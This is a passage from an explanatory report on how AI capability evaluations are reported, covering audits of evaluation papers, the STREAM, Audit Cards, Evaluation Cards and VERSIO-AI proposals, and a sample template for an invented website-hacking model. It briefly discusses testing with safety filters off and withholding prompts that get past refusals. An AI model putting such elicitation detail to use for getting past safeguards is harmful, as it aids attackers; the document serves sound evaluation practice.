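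The size of this gap depends heavily on what is assumed about missing test dates. When a paper didn't date its tests, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that they took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay would raise the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year would lower it to 3.83. For the 746 papers with a usable date and a score for the model, the median was 3.52 points. Authors who date their tests may tend to choose newer models, so the median may be different for the other papers. The audit is good evidence that researchers tend to test models behind the frontier, but much weaker evidence of how far behind those models are.

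Testing an older model isn't a mistake in itself, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out. A hospital that still uses GPT-4o would want a careful study of it. The audit didn't repeat any tests with newer models, so it can't show which conclusions would change. Gringras and Salahshoor had predicted that papers with negative conclusions about AI would use more outdated models than papers with positive ones, but the audit found no significant evidence of this.

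### What developers and other evaluators leave out

AI developers' long reports on the safety tests of their new models have gaps too. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) then compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with that standard.

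Together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly for at least one test, and eight of those fully. The best-documented single test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The best in the Claude 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Different developers included different details, so each could improve by adding details the others already report.

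None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria, which included full details of elicitation, an example test question, and a statement of what evidence would disprove the report's conclusions. Without the elicitation details, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a poor attempt to get good results from it.

All three people who made this comparison had helped to write STREAM, and deciding whether a report meets a criterion takes some judgement. They tried to limit the effect of their own views by having two people assess most tests independently and by inviting the companies to object. The reports came out before STREAM, so the scores don't show that anyone ignored it. Reed and colleagues chose reports among the most detailed of their time, which suggests a typical report would have scored lower.

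One of their examples is a virology troubleshooting test made by SecureBio. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59 percent. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

OpenAI stated which version of the test it had used, but readers had no indication that the choice mattered. OpenAI couldn't easily have given one, because SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards. Reporting results from a second version of a test, where one exists, is more useful than naming the version used.

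*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on leading AI systems, from both developers and outside evaluators, rating each kind of information from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive). Descriptions of what the evaluators had tested averaged 1.25, but information about their access and resources averaged 0.35. A reader of a typical report would know that someone had tested a model's hacking skills, but not whether they had two days or two months to do it.

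*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined existing databases of scores into the largest collection of results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It found that 96.5 percent of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on output length. Where a developer and an outside party had reported the same result, the developers' records included none of these settings, while the outside parties' records included 16.6 percent of them. Some of the 96.5 percent may be results whose settings appear in the original paper but were never copied into the databases.

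### What the reporting proposals ask for

STREAM, Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards all provide evidence about current practice and propose ways to improve reporting. Gringras and Salahshoor add a fourth proposal, a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. The proposals overlap, but each covers some conditions in more detail than the others.

| Proposal | Elicitation and tools | Computation and attempts | Access and safeguards | Intended use |
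|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Elicitation techniques, in "sufficient detail" | Number of runs | Safeguards active during the test | The threat the test is relevant to, and what results would rule it in or out |
| Audit Cards | How the evaluators set up the test | Computation, time and funding | What evaluators could see or change, with or without safeguards | The goal of the test and the context of use |
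| VERSIO-AI | Prompts, tools and harness | Reasoning effort and runs per question | Provider and method of access | Whether the claim is about the best models, deployed ones or one price tier |
| Evaluation Cards | Prompt template and reasoning setting | Limit on output length | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the result | Goals and context of the test |

The differences come from the intended readers. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for people who need to judge a developer's claims about dangerous capabilities, so they ask for the reasoning that connects a score to a threat. Staufer and colleagues focus more on the evaluators, including how they were chosen and who paid them. They also suggest stating what would make the findings out of date, such as substantial fine-tuning.

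VERSIO-AI is a checklist for researchers who test an existing model on a practical task. Gringras and Salahshoor think journals should reject a paper without review if it omits any of three items: the exact model version, the kind of capability it makes claims about and, where relevant, whether reasoning was on. In the checklist's separate specification, the grounds for rejection are instead a missing model version or a missing evaluation date. Gringras and Salahshoor haven't yet reconciled the two rules.

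A journal could require all four. The date takes a few words, and when a product doesn't show users the exact model version, the date may be the only clue to which one they tested.

#### The AI Security Institute's checklist

The checklist that accompanies the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* mainly covers how to do the testing. Researchers following it set a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a small pilot study. They then fix obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also report techniques that failed, so colleagues don't repeat them.

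Elicitation can matter as much as the choice of model. The institute cites research in which it improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. The institute also varies its elicitation to reflect what attackers with different skills and computing resources could do. A report that states only "we used standard elicitation techniques" therefore omits a large part of what determined the score.

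#### Who uses the proposals

The elicitation checklist has the clearest record of use. The AI Security Institute standardised its elicitation experiments across its research teams, and its advice has since spread to other countries through *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which gives guidance to outside evaluators. That document comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of nine countries and the European Union.

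The network refers evaluators to the institute's protocol and recommends its way of dividing test questions. Evaluators use two to five questions for exploration, typically 70 to 80 percent for improving the prompts and settings, and the rest only for the final result, so that a lucky prompt doesn't inflate it. The network also asks them to document each change they make, the reasoning effort, the state of the safeguards and the company serving the model, because the same model can perform differently depending on which company runs it.

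Evaluation Cards already runs as an online tool, and it can include a developer's results without the developer signing up. VERSIO-AI was still a candidate standard open for comment in September 2026. STREAM and Audit Cards are voluntary, and the reports that researchers have scored against them predate them, so the scores don't measure adoption. Reuel and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that most reporting proposals existed only as documents, without the software needed for large-scale use.

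### A short report template

The main checklists in STREAM and VERSIO-AI have no separate item for whether scores were still rising when testing stopped, or for which decisions the result can't support. Someone using the result needs to know both, so the template below adds them to the most useful items from the existing proposals.

The last column shows example entries for Finder-2, an invented model that looks for security flaws in websites. Like the model in the earlier example, it succeeds in 45 percent of attempts with expert prompts and tools, and on 70 percent of websites when testers count the best of many attempts.

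| Item | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | Exact version, who served it and when the tests ran | Finder-2, version 0901, served by its developer, 14 to 25 September 2026 |
| Safeguards | Which were on, and how the scoring treated refusals | Filters off, refusal training unchanged. The 12 refusals in 1,000 attempts count as failures |
| Harness and tools | Software, tools and any human help | Public harness with a browser, a code interpreter and two security scanners. No human help |
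| Elicitation | Methods, the testers' skills and person-hours | Two engineers, one a security specialist, spent 200 hours on 14 prompts and three harness designs. No fine-tuning |
| Budget and attempts | Limit per attempt and number of attempts | Ten attempts per website, each limited to $4 |
| Success rule and result | What counts as success, who checks it and how attempts combine | An automatic check that the model's code triggers a known flaw in a copy of the website. 45% of attempts succeeded, and at least one of ten succeeded on 70 of 100 websites |
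| Gains when testing stopped | Whether more attempts, computation or elicitation was still raising scores | More attempts: hardly (69% of websites after five, 70% after ten). More elicitation: yes (the last 40 hours raised success on practice websites from 43% to 47% of attempts) |
| Decisions supported | Uses for which these conditions are suitable | Comparing Finder-2 with models tested in the same way. A low estimate for skilled attackers who get past the filters but can't fine-tune the model |
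| Decisions not supported | Uses that need conditions the testers left out | Publishing the weights (no fine-tuning). Selling to small firms (no ordinary users). Predicting attacks on live sites (nobody was defending the copies) |

The filled-in column takes less than a page, and the people from the earlier example can quickly tell whether the result applies to them. The small firm can see that neither 45 nor 70 percent describes what its own staff would achieve, and the developer can see that it needs another test before publishing the weights. If the report had said only that Finder-2 "finds flaws in 70 percent of websites", both might have used the figure.

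Person-hours are a rough measure of elicitation, since an expert may achieve more in 20 hours than a beginner does in 200, so the template also includes the testers' skills. A reader can use the hours and skills together to compare the testers with the attacker or customer they have in mind. For example, an attacker with six months and a team of specialists could probably get more out of Finder-2 than two engineers did in 200 hours.

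The row on gains summarises what a curve of scores against budget would show, and also covers human effort. In the example, running 20 attempts instead of ten would probably raise the score only a little, but another month of work on the prompts and harness might raise it a lot.

The example follows the network's advice on dividing the test. The testers used four of their 400 websites for exploration, 296 for practice and 100 for the final result. The success rate fell from 47 percent on the practice websites to 45 percent on the final ones, perhaps because the engineers had fitted their prompts too closely to the practice set. A full report should also state the 95 percent confidence interval for the 70 percent figure, which runs from about 60 to 78 percent because there were only 100 final websites.

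A report of a null result should also state how often the same method succeeds on a model already known to have the capability. The most important conditions should appear in the headline or abstract, since many people will read nothing else. For example, a newspaper has room to print "With expert prompts, security tools and ten attempts per website, Finder-2 exploited known flaws in 70 percent of test websites" instead of "AI can hack most websites".

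### Security and commercial secrecy

Some details, such as a prompt that reliably gets past a model's refusals, would help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave these out of the public report, give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publish that party's statement. Reed and colleagues counted such statements as meeting the relevant criteria in their comparison.

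This arrangement requires readers to trust someone else's judgement, so the statement should be specific. "We reviewed the elicitation methods and support the conclusions" gives readers little information about the review. It would be better to state that the reviewers saw all 14 prompts, tried three themselves and got similar results. In most cases, though, the template doesn't require the sensitive details. It covers how many prompts the engineers tried, not their wording.

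A company may also want to keep its harness design secret from rivals, and its contracts may prevent it from naming a supplier. It can still state which tools the harness included, how many attempts the model had and what each attempt cost. If it doesn't state the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether a 70 percent success rate is for one attempt or a hundred, and they shouldn't use that rate for a decision where the number matters.

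Secrecy is a bigger concern when outside evaluators need access to the model itself. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that some kinds of access could let evaluators work out details of a model's design, and that evaluators who work for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. They think companies can manage these risks with methods other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not take them away. Controlled interfaces can also let evaluators run deeper tests without a copy of the weights.

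Charnock and colleagues also propose three access levels that a report could cite:

- AL1: evaluators can send requests and read the outputs, and get minimal information about the model.
- AL2: they can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and get substantial information.
- AL3: they have full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model, and comprehensive information.

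A label such as "AL1, five working days" reveals nothing confidential, but it shows that the evaluators couldn't have tested what an attacker with the weights could do. The time matters as much as the level, because a short evaluation leaves little time to build a harness or repeat a test that went wrong. Two outside groups, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

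### Cost and length

Stating the conditions of a test takes far less work than running it. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that their three essential items would take about 500 characters, or two sentences. Evaluation software can also record many settings automatically. Testing under additional conditions takes much more work, but the template doesn't require it. "No fine-tuning" is an acceptable entry and is much more useful than not mentioning fine-tuning.

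Small teams may still struggle to document everything, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats which items they should prioritize as an open question. The model version, date, number of attempts and success rule are reasonable choices, because they take only a few lines to report, can completely change what a score means, and are usually impossible for a reader to work out afterwards. Person-hours are another reasonable choice, since they are easy to record during a project and nearly impossible to reconstruct a year later.

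The cost of model access is harder to reduce. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that research funders should pay for it and make grants conditional on disclosure, though they don't estimate how much this would help. Meanwhile, a university team that can afford only a cheap model can still publish a useful study, as long as it names the model and limits its conclusions accordingly.

Longer reports could also make things worse if nobody reads them. Reuel and colleagues point out that checklists duplicate work developers have already done for other reports, and that few people have adopted this kind of documentation in the past. Their tool therefore fills in its records from existing sources and offers separate views for researchers and policymakers. A reader can trace a headline score back to the test behind it. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on one part of a benchmark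 called MATH-500.

Software like this can find and organise only what someone wrote down. The gaps in 96.5 percent of its records are a reason to collect a few conditions during testing, in a standard form that people and software can read. Developers can then put the one-page template at the front of a report and the logs, prompts and statistical details in an appendix for the few readers who need them.

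### When the test itself is poor

A complete report can describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM assesses the quality of reporting rather than of the evaluation. Under Staufer and colleagues' scoring, a report could get full marks for its section on review by admitting that nobody had reviewed the work and justifying the omission. VERSIO-AI has the same limitation, since authors can perfectly describe a bad prompting strategy.

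Suppose a tester spends two hours writing one prompt, gives the model a single attempt at each task and finds no dangerous capability. If the report states these conditions, a developer worried about skilled attackers won't mistake the result for that of a three-month investigation, which a less detailed report could have described in the same sentence. The added detail doesn't make the result itself any more useful to that developer.

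Disclosure therefore works best alongside minimum standards for the testing itself, like those in the EU's Code of Practice. A regulator could reject a null result if evaluators spent less than a set number of hours on elicitation, and a hospital could refuse to buy software that nobody had tested with nurses. They can enforce these rules only if reports state how many hours evaluators spent and who the test users were.

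The statements also have to be true. A developer could exaggerate the hours it spent on elicitation or leave out an unfavourable run, and readers of the public report could not tell. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs of each test, labelled to show which were trial runs and which produced the final result. An outside reviewer with access to those logs could count the attempts, check how the scoring treated refusals and see whether the testers chose their success rule before they saw the results.
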